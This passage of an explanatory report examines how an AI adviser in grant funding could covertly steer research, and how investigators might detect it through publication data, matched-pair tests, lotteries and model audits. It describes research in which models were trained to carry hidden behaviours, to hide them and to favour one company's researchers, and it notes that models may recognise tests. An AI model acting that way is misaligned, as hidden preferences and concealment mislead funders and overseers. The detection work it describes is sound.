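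Not knowing the beneficiary creates a second problem after the search. Among 50 topics, some will always have grown or shrunk, and people can easily invent a motive afterwards. They could explain growth in battery research by saying the AI wants more power for its computers, or a decline by saying it wants to stop people from building robots that compete with it. A change in a topic doesn't support a theory that could also have explained the opposite change.

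One remedy is to use separate data for searching and testing. The investigator looks through one year's papers for the most suspicious change, writes down the topic and direction, and tests that single prediction on another year's papers. The test can then use the lower thresholds in the top row of the table, although the search can still pick the wrong topic. The method also works only if the steering continues. A topic that grew once because of a news story would probably fail the test, but a slow, harmless trend could pass it.

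A secret loyalty would narrow the search because it has a human beneficiary. An investigator could list ten plausible principals, predict one topic each would want to promote or suppress, and test only those ten topics. As the table shows, that would lower the threshold from 101 papers to 83 when topics drift naturally. If the real principal wasn't on the list, though, the investigator would probably find nothing.

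Publication data are much more useful for tracing a known suspect than for finding a new one. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) started with a network already known for selling authorship and traced it through nearly 2,000 papers. Nearly a quarter of those papers had links to grants. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, 23% still had links to a grant after the network was exposed in 2022. She recommends that funders examine who has published with whom before they award money. That could expose a group of collaborators, but it could miss scientists favoured by the same AI, who might never have met.

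Even when a shift is well established, as with the decline in alcohol policy research that the NIH working group found, publication data wouldn't show what caused it. An investigator would still have to rerun the model on the original proposals.

A grant awarded in 2027 may not lead to papers until 2029 or later, and the two-year test would take longer still. The proposals and the model's outputs could disappear years before anyone noticed that the literature had changed, unless the foundation had saved them.

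## AI already at work in grant systems

A change in what scientists want to study appears in their grant proposals years before it appears in their papers. Investigators rarely see it there because funders keep rejected proposals confidential. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead went to two large American research universities, which gave them every proposal their scientists had submitted for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. About 1,600 had gone to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, and about 4,100 to the NIH. The researchers also collected the public summaries of all 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards from those years.

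The researchers wanted to know whether proposals written with AI describe a different kind of research. They weren't looking for an AI with aims of its own, and no one has found one steering grants on purpose.

### Measuring AI's share of a proposal

Qian and colleagues estimated AI use from word counts. They took 6,000 NSF abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, reduce each one to bullet points and then expand those into a new abstract. They did the same with NIH abstracts. They could then see which words were more common in the AI versions than in the originals.

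Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch, the best guess is that AI wrote or rewrote a quarter of the batch. The actual method combines many words and finds the AI share that makes the whole text most likely.

The estimates barely changed until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. Abstracts from 2023 onward fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one centred on an AI share of about 10–15%.

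Qian and colleagues measured how unusual each project was using SPECTER2, software that turns scientific texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 (most like recent awards) to 100 (least like them).

The table shows what went with a move from low AI use (the 25th percentile) to high AI use (the 75th).

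| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from each award | No clear difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers from each award | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The confidential proposals were also less distinctive when AI use was higher, so the agencies' choices can't be the whole explanation. The shift is small, since a typical NSF project would move only from the 50th percentile of distinctiveness to the 45th. The four-percentage-point increase in the chance of funding matters more to an applicant. If 20% of proposals normally succeed, an increase to 24% means a fifth more awards.

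### What the comparison rules out

These figures come from comparing each scientist's AI-heavy abstracts with the same scientist's other abstracts. Lasting differences between scientists therefore can't explain the result, such as cautious scientists liking both AI and safe topics.

It doesn't rule out explanations based on differences between a scientist's own proposals. A scientist might let AI draft a routine follow-up to an existing project and write a more ambitious proposal without AI. The AI-assisted proposal would then be less distinctive even though AI had no effect on the idea.

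AI might also change the wording without changing the research. SPECTER2 processes only text, so describing the same project in more standard language could place it closer to last year's awards. Qian and colleagues had the data to check this in thousands of abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten without changing the underlying projects. If the rewritten versions were closer to earlier awards than the originals, wording alone would explain part of the drop. The team's published checks cover other matters, such as promotional words and different ways of measuring distance.

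The NIH funding result is the least certain. It is statistically significant only when each scientist is compared with themselves. Across different scientists, the link was about a third as large and could easily have been chance. Perhaps the heaviest AI users were weaker applicants to begin with, which would hide a real benefit in that comparison. But the result comes from only two universities and excludes scientists who submitted just one proposal.

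The study also can't show that either agency's whole portfolio has narrowed. Qian and colleagues calculated the ranks separately for each year, so they average about 50 every year. These ranks show that AI-heavy projects are more conventional than other projects from the same year, but not whether projects in 2025 were more conventional than projects in 2021.

Even so, the pattern is plausible and worrying. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian said that, as far as his team knows, both agencies still rely on human reviewers. He suggested, describing this as speculation, that NIH reviewers may reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that template.

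Besides the four routes described earlier, a model that helps scientists write proposals could influence research even at a funder that uses no AI. If many applicants in a field asked the same model which idea to pursue, the committee would choose from proposals the model had shaped, and the funder's records would not show this. Qian's method would not catch it either, because an AI that suggests an idea may leave no trace in the abstract.

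### Narrower science

James Evans and colleagues found a similar tension across the natural sciences in an analysis of 41 million papers, published in *Nature* in 2026. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) reports that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5% and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%.

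The measured gains for individual scientists probably overstate the tools' effect, since ambitious scientists with large laboratories may adopt them first. The narrowing could arise because established fields have more data for the software to work on, even without any preference built into it.

Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, argues that AI mostly speeds up a system that already rewarded safe work. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 69% of American scientists said the pursuit of quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Much of the caution an investigator would find today therefore has causes other than AI.

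### A flood of applications

Committees also have far more proposals to read. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises application numbers that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected from 12 funders in six countries and published in *Nature* in 2026. Applications rose by 17% from 2022 to 2024 and by 57% from 2022 to 2025, which implies a rise of about a third in the last year. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

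Rees and Wilsdon think AI is responsible for much of the rise in applications, but Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* quotes them as saying it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" its part. Scientists may also be applying more often because money is scarce elsewhere. If a funder's budget stays the same, 57% more applications will cut a 20% success rate to under 13%, and rejected applicants may then apply again.

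Rees expects AI agents to push the cost of producing an application to zero, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. He and Wilsdon also warn of "quality compression", in which AI improves weak proposals more than excellent ones, making it harder for reviewers to tell them apart.

Compressing the scores would give a biased AI adviser more influence over which proposals get funded. Suppose a funder supports the top 10% of proposals, the scores have a standard deviation of one point, and an AI takes 0.2 points off every proposal on one subject. If that subject makes up a small part of the competition, its proposals' chance of funding falls from 10% to about 7%. If compression halves the spread of scores, the same 0.2-point reduction cuts their chance to less than 5%. Each score would also look more reasonable because the proposals'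 scores would be so close together.

Rees and Wilsdon oppose banning AI-written applications because they doubt anyone could enforce a ban. They suggest that funders use AI themselves to profile applicants, compare their records with their claims and draw up shortlists. They acknowledge that this could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded and disadvantage newcomers and emerging fields. At a seminar described in RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, they recommended giving more weight to what AI agents can't fake, such as a track record of delivering good ideas.

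Relying on track records would make sense if every applicant had earned their record on equal terms. But if an AI had influenced earlier grants, a funder that did this would carry that influence into later ones, like the public funder in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

### How funders use AI

Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues worked with 13 funders on three continents to find out how they were using AI (*Funding by Algorithm*, 2025). The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals to reviewers. Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI to score proposals before the main review. Other funders use AI after they have paid out grants. Norway's research council, for example, has used it to assess the effects of research on society.

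Bias could enter most obviously through scoring, but it could also enter when software matches proposals to reviewers. A reviewer who dislikes a method may reject a proposal that another would have rated highly. Matching software could therefore change what gets funded by sending unusual proposals to unsympathetic reviewers, even if humans made every scoring and rejection decision. There is no evidence that the Swiss system does this.

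Newman-Griffis and colleagues firmly reject letting AI make funding decisions. The backers of Grant Guardian, a tool that foundations use to vet organisations seeking money, take the same position. One of them says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the tool "doesn't make a decision". A foundation employee who uses it likes that it holds every applicant to the same criteria. This consistency is an advantage over tired committees, but if the criteria were skewed, the tool would apply the same skew to everyone, whereas the prejudices of different reviewers partly cancel out.

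Keeping a human in charge helps only if that person has time to check the AI's work and disagree with it. Wagh and Hanna argue in *The Future of Grant-Making* that adding reviewers or taking longer isn't sustainable for funders with few staff and frequent competitions. These funders are the most likely to need AI, but their lack of staff time also makes them the least able to check it.

A surge in applications can lead a funder to start using AI. OpenAI's *From 90 applications to 200, without losing rigor* (2026) describes how Kim Davis, president of the Carl B. and Florence E. King Foundation, a small Texas foundation, turned to GPT-5 to help decide which applications to fund. The foundation usually received about 90 per round, but this time more than 200 arrived. Davis liked that the model gave reasons for its answers: "it tells me why it's the right one".

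The King Foundation isn't a science funder, it gives away only $3.3 million a year, and OpenAI published the story to promote its product. Most of the detail is about mission statements, so the model's influence on the awards may have been slight. But persuasive reasons would make a biased adviser hard to overrule, and applicants would have had little way of knowing about the model if OpenAI hadn't written about it.

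### Money and credits from AI companies

AI companies have also become research funders. Some of what they give is cash, and some is credits for using their models.

When Anthropic launched its AI for Science programme in May 2025, it said its own team, including subject experts, would review applications. The team would judge scientists on their contributions to science, the potential impact of the project and how much AI could speed it up. In July 2026, Anthropic began choosing themes as well, starting with a call on rare genetic diseases that offered up to $50,000 in credits over six months and listed examples of suitable projects (Anthropic, 2026).

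The programme then grew quickly. Most of its credits went to biology until August, when Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) opened it to other fields and offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. In October, Anthropic's *Partnerships* listed a commitment of $150 million over three years to Genesis, the federal programme whose priorities leave out climate science. Later that month, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 scientific foundations, institutions and research groups.

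A foundation that passes a company's credits to scientists is a funding intermediary, as the Optica Foundation was for Huawei. Unlike Huawei, Anthropic announced its partnerships, so applicants can find out whose credits they are using.

Other AI companies' charities give cash. Google's charitable arm awarded $36 million to 17 organisations using AI on climate and health problems (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). The OpenAI Foundation aims to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and Fortune (2026) reports that it had earlier committed $25 billion to similar causes.

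The OpenAI Foundation's biggest scientific project so far is on Alzheimer's disease. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* describes more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. The foundation chose five lines of research after consulting outside scientists, and four of them explicitly involve AI, such as designing drugs or mapping the causes of the disease. According to the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement, *Head of AI for Alzheimer's*, a single person will develop theories of how to make progress, recommend grants and direct hundreds of millions of dollars over time.

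### Good works and independence

The case for these programmes is strong. Companies have little reason to develop treatments for a disease that affects a few hundred people, and Anthropic's rare disease call helps scientists who work on such diseases. The OpenAI Foundation plans to test off-patent treatments that no drug company can expect to profit from, including a shingles vaccine. Neither looks like "safe" research meant to protect a product. Credits also let university scientists use models they couldn't otherwise afford.

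Still, every funder that asks how much AI can speed up a project favours questions that suit AI. AI companies can reasonably ask this, and they do so openly. But it pushes science toward subjects with plenty of data, the same direction that the 41-million-paper study found. Anthropic admits in its rare disease call that its model can't help where data are too scarce or disorganised. Scientists working on problems with such data would gain little from credits, however important the problems are.

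Planning tools could have a similar effect. Scientists at the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute will use Claude to help plan their work under partnerships with Anthropic. This may lead to better experiments, but it also lets one company's model influence which experiments they choose, and grant records would not show that influence.

*Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes critics who see donations by AI companies as a bid for goodwill at a time when many people fear the technology. The companies answer that their structures protect the public interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against a wider purpose, and the OpenAI Foundation says it operates independently of the company. But the foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI's shares in a 2025 restructuring, so it will have more to give away if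 the company does well.

Dependence on AI wealth matters most in AI safety research, because that field studies AI companies' own products. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a major funder of this research, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only part of that money would go to safety.

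The potential sums are large. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, though the plan still needed shareholder approval when Gamboa reported on it in October. At the $965 billion valuation given in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026), those shares would be worth about $48 billion. The company's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

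Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. If a safety group's main donors hold AI shares, research that badly damaged the companies would also shrink the group's future budget. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

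That pressure seems weak for any single study, since few research papers affect a share price. The grant also gave Redwood income that didn't come from OpenAI, which is better than having the company under investigation pay for everything. Some donors give because they think AI is dangerous, so they may welcome bad news. The bigger risk is that researchers who hope for more money gradually censor themselves. A few thousand dollars of credits could start a "snowball" like the one in alcohol research. No study has yet compared what safety researchers work on before and after they receive AI money.

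### Steering against a moving background

All this makes deliberate steering harder to recognise. Comparing funders that use AI with those that don't accounts for ordinary drift, but not for narrowing caused by AI itself. If research on how models conceal their aims declines at the foundations that use AI, the AI adviser might be suppressing that research, or it might simply give lower scores to any subject without a long record of past awards.

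Ordinary narrowing should hurt all unusual subjects about equally, while a hidden preference should hurt one subject more than others that are equally unusual. An investigator could use Qian's distance measure to pick comparison subjects that are as far from recently funded work as research on concealment is.

But subtracting the ordinary narrowing leaves a smaller loss to detect. In the earlier example, an investigator who already suspected a topic with 200 papers a year could detect a loss of about 35 if there was no natural drift. If the topic loses 50 papers and equally unusual topics lose 20 each, only 30 of the lost papers are left to explain, which is too few to detect.

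Comparing AI models from different companies offers another clue. If they all mark down unusual proposals, the cause is probably something they share, such as training on past science. If only one also marks down research on concealment, that model deserves a closer look. This comparison would miss a preference that all the models learned from similar training data.

An AI system could most easily steer research by holding back a new subject, because the ordinary narrowing of research topics already disadvantages new subjects. Promoting an unusual subject would carry a greater risk of detection, since that subject would grow at funders that use AI while similar subjects shrank.

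Investigators are also running out of proposals prepared without AI. Qian and colleagues could use abstracts from 2021 as examples of human writing, but these become less useful as scientific subjects change. A funder could create a baseline for its own decisions by having people assess a random sample of proposals each year without AI advice. It couldn't create a similar baseline for the proposals themselves, because applicants may have asked a chatbot for their ideas.

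## Experiments on AI judges and hidden aims

Past grants differ in many ways at once, so an investigator comparing them can rarely tell what caused a difference. An experimenter can change one thing, such as who wrote a proposal, and keep everything else the same. If an AI model's score then changes consistently, the experimenter knows why. Researchers have used experiments to test AI models as judges and to search them for hidden aims.

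### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five language models 100 scientific papers without their abstracts and had each model write new ones. They then showed the models pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one by a human and one by an AI, and asked which paper they would recommend for a literature review. They ran similar tests with advertisements for 109 products and plot summaries of 250 films.

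The AI abstracts might have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the AI abstract, models chose it 78% of the time and people chose it 61% of the time. The 17-percentage-point gap is the estimate of bias. The gap was much larger for product advertisements, where models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time and people only 36%. The comparison with people is shaky because it relied on 13 research assistants, only six of whom judged each kind of text.

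Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the models may have favoured some feature of the style without recognising AI authorship.

Models also don't seem to favour their own writing over that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed nearly 22,000 of the choices and found that models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. A five-point difference would almost certainly have been detected. Comparing different companies' models would therefore probably not reveal a shared preference for model-written text.

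The order of the texts also determined about 40% of the choices in a typical run where the researchers had recorded it. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to balance this out, and a foundation that asks a model to compare proposals would need to do the same.

### The same test on research proposals

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real grant review. For each of eight projects, a researcher wrote a one-page proposal, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four scientists and two newer AI models then gave each of the 32 proposals a score out of five, without being told who had written it.

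| Reviewer | Average for human-written proposals | Average for AI-written proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

Both AI reviewers gave the AI-written proposals higher average scores than the human-written ones. Better ideas can't explain the gap, because the human and AI authors started from the same idea. Better planning might explain some of it, but the scientists saw no overall difference in quality. The sample was small and the scientists often disagreed with one another, but the gap appeared in all eight projects with both AI reviewers.

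The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where the AI reviewers gave AI-written proposals close to full marks, and smallest for the choice of methods. In another experiment, *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in six British proposals and found that AI reviewers mostly missed the ones that made a proposal less clear. The two experiments used different proposals, but together they suggest that AI reviewers may reward text that looks clear whether or not it is.

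A preference for AI writing could steer research even if the model didn't favor any subject. Suppose scientists in one field use AI to write half of their proposals, and those in another field use it for a fifth. If an AI reviewer adds 0.9 points to every AI-written proposal, the first field's average score will rise by 0.27 points more than the second's. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because many proposals mix human and AI text. But an investigator who saw money moving toward the first field could easily mistake the shift for the result of a hidden aim.

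The foundation could test whether writing style is moving money toward one field by having software rewrite all the proposals in the same style and then scoring them again. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting answers this way cut models' preference for their own work by a third to a half. If the money still moved toward that field, style would be a less likely explanation.

### Do AI judges prefer some topics?

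Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two openly available models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, using the criteria from Britain's official assessment of university research. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to give high scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. The word "virus", for example, appeared in 8.7% of the articles it scored above the median and 3.2% of those below.

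Articles on viruses might really be better, and no one has a perfect measure of quality to check against. To address this, Thelwall compared the two models' scores for the same articles. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to research on machine learning. If two models consistently differ about a topic, they can't both be right, so at least one must have been biased.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can lean the same way across thousands of decisions, which the adviser route requires. It isn't evidence of a hidden aim, and the models were scoring published articles rather than proposals. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that both models share. Their average scores for the 15 journals were almost perfectly correlated, which could mean that both recognised the better journals or that both had the same bias.

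Neither Thelwall nor Liu and colleagues tested whether models give lower scores to research on concealment. A foundation could test this with matched pairs of proposals that differ only in subject. If the score difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 50 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.2 points. The hard part would be writing pairs that experts agree are equally good.

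### How much a small bias would matter

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 2,267 real applications to two British research councils. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of an individual reviewer, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation between two human reviewers was only slightly higher, at 0.24. The gap was much wider for members of the final panels, whose correlation averaged 0.14 with the model and 0.38 with one another.

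When honest reviewers disagree this much, disagreement alone won't reveal a biased model. The AI judge's scores were also bunched together, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points in one engineering competition, compared with 0.82 for the human reviewers. With a spread this narrow, deducting 0.1 points would roughly halve a subject's chance of funding in the earlier example of compressed scores.

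Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation limits this risk by not letting its AI reject proposals alone. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a system in which a proposal misses full review only if the AI and two human reviewers all judge it weak. This protects a good proposal from a hostile AI as long as one of the two reviewers disagrees with the AI. It offers less protection against an AI that favours a subject, because the AI can keep a weak proposal in the competition by scoring it generously. Three experts then review that proposal in full, so the AI's score alone can't win it a grant.

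The British experiment also shows how a funder can test AI without exposing confidential ideas. The researchers ran openly available models on a secure system that the funder controlled and kept offline. An investigator could rerun a foundation's AI adviser in the same way if the foundation had used an open model and kept the proposals.

### Searching a model for a planted aim

Matched pairs work only if the investigator can guess which subject a model is biased against. A model audit is a structured examination meant to find aims or behaviour that don't show up in normal use, and the auditors start without knowing what to look for.

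In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover an AI model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

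The successful teams searched the training data, which included documents describing the flaws, and used sparse autoencoders, software that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. There were only four teams, so skill or luck could explain some of the difference. But the training data used to plant an aim would clearly help anyone looking for that aim.

Human teams can play this game only once, because they then know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built a test that an AI investigator can repeat. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, an openly available model, using four combinations of training methods, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

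With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another AI to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than this, so access to a model's weights may matter less than Marks's exercise suggests. However, none of the tools let the investigator search the training data.

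Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools ranged from 51% for models trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, to 22% for models trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training. An investigator who didn't know how someone had planted a secret loyalty wouldn't know what success rate to expect.

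One of the 14 behaviours resembles that of a biased grant reviewer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, because the investigator had no reason to mention Anthropic. Another tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and in these messages the model claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this claim and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

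### How realistic are planted aims?

These experiments are fairly good stand-ins for a secret loyalty, which is also a planted aim, but they are much weaker evidence about an aim that arises by accident in training. AuditBench's models learned each behaviour from thousands of examples or documents on that one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model. They warn that aims that emerge more gradually might be spread through the model and harder to find.

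An accidental preference could also be easier to find if training had not taught the model to hide it. Nobody planted the models' preference for AI writing, and researchers found it without looking inside the models. But they had to think of testing for it, and a foundation might not think to test for a preference about an obscure subject.

Every model in AuditBench also had something to find, whereas a foundation wouldn't know whether its adviser had a hidden aim. If an auditor supplied ten guesses, at least nine might be wrong, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden aim in a model that had none. The researchers also note that the original Llama model may have had quirks of its own, so some of the "wrong" guesses could have been correct.

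### Auditing a rented model

Like the team that failed in Marks's exercise, a foundation that pays to use a commercial model can send messages and read answers but can't examine the weights or the training data. The provider may also prevent customers from writing the start of the model's answer or making it play the user, which would rule out some of AuditBench's most useful tools. With an openly available model, the foundation could examine the weights, but the developer may still keep the training data private.

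The foundation has one advantage over an outside auditor because it knows exactly what it uses the model for. It could run hundreds of tests on real proposals in its own field, whereas a general audit might never test how the model judges grants.

Foundations could instead rely on auditors with better access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents. Few foundations could negotiate similar access.

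Even a developer's own evidence may not rule out hidden aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affected their behaviour everywhere, but it also listed ways this could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. A grant adviser that marked down one subject but otherwise behaved normally would be an example of such misalignment.

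Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

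That reasoning does little to reassure a foundation, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe may still be able to call a proposal unfeasible. A slight bias against one research topic might not even count as severe misalignment in a report about catastrophic harm.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. Anthropic did remove material from METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR reports that the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping its competitors. METR was free to disclose that the redactions affected its findings, but readers still have to trust its account of evidence they can't see.

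### Comparing AI-assisted choices with a lottery

Testing a model shows how it scores proposals, but not whether staff follow its advice. To find out whether AI-assisted selection changes what gets funded, a foundation could compare it with a partial lottery.

Human reviewers would first decide, without AI, which proposals were good enough to fund. The foundation would then randomly split those proposals in half. A committee using AI would choose 100 from one half, and a computer would draw 100 at random from the other. Any natural drift in what scientists proposed that year would affect both halves about equally.

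Suppose that 45% of the AI-assisted grants and 30% of the lottery grants fund research on harmless AI errors. The average share is 37.5%, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 100), or about 0.068. The z-score is 0.15 / 0.068, or about 2.2. If AI-assisted selection had no effect on that topic's share, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. As with publication data, the foundation would need to have named the topic in advance.

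A smaller bias would take far more grants to detect. The table gives the number of grants needed for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, if the topic makes up 30% of the fundable proposals.

| Topic's true share under AI-assisted selection | Grants needed in each group | AI-assisted grants needed if the investigator can see the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 | 44 |
| 45% | 163 | 78 |
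| 40% | 356 | 172 |
| 35% | 1,377 | 676 |

A foundation that made 50 grants a year in each group would need about 28 years to detect a shift from 30% to 35%. Ten such foundations using the same model could do it in less than three years if they pooled their results.

The last column is lower because the foundation already knows what a lottery would produce on average. If 30% of the fundable proposals are about harmless errors, an average draw will also have 30%. Staff could therefore compare the AI-assisted choices with the whole pool without running a lottery. Outsiders can't do this because they don't see the rejected proposals, but they could use a published list of lottery winners to estimate what was in the pool.

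The comparison fails if AI helps decide which proposals are fundable, because both groups would then have lost the same research.

### Was it the AI?

A difference between the two groups would show that selection had favoured a topic, but the committee might have favoured it without the AI's help. To test whether the AI's advice was responsible, the foundation could choose at random which proposals the committee judges with the advice and which without. If research on concealment does worse only when the committee has the advice, the advice is the likely cause.

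If 20% of concealment proposals succeed without AI advice and 10% succeed with it, detecting even that large an effect would require about 200 concealment proposals in each group. The foundation in the earlier shortlist example received 40 a year, or 20 for each group, so the experiment would take ten years.

The AI may also have favoured a topic because the proposals on it were better. The foundation could test this by asking experts to score a random sample of chosen and rejected proposals, without telling them which were chosen or showing them the AI's assessments. If the experts also gave higher scores to proposals on harmless errors, quality would be a reasonable explanation. If only the AI favoured them, bias would be more likely.

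This would be slow because experts disagree with each other. If scores vary as much as those in the British applications, detecting a bias of 0.2 points would take about 250 proposals on the suspected topic and 250 on other topics. Matched pairs are a better place to start because the experimenter makes the two proposals in each pair as similar as possible, so there is much less noise in the difference between their scores. The model can also read thousands of pages overnight.

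But a model that recognises a matched pair as a test might judge it fairly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two main AI reviewers correctly identified the author of every proposal, so they might also notice an artificial pair. The lottery comparison uses the model's ordinary work, which contains nothing unusual for it to notice. The foundation would only have to keep its plans for the comparison out of any files the model could read.

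### Lotteries that funders already run

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery to award its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy began using one for small research grants in 2022.

Germany's Volkswagen Foundation came closest to the comparison described here. In its Experiment! programme, which funded unusual ideas, a jury chose some projects and the foundation drew others by lot from the proposals that had passed an initial check. The lottery began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so it was compared with an ordinary human jury. No funder appears to have published a similar comparison for AI-assisted selection.

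Funders might object that a lottery throws away useful judgment. Thelwall and colleagues argue that if AI scores tend to agree with experts' scores, choosing by AI score should yield better proposals than choosing at random. This is a good argument against drawing lots among all applicants, but a weaker one when every proposal in the draw has already passed review, particularly if reviewers agree as little as they did in the British data. A funder that already runs a partial lottery has a randomly selected group for comparison, and could set aside part of the same pool for a committee that uses AI.
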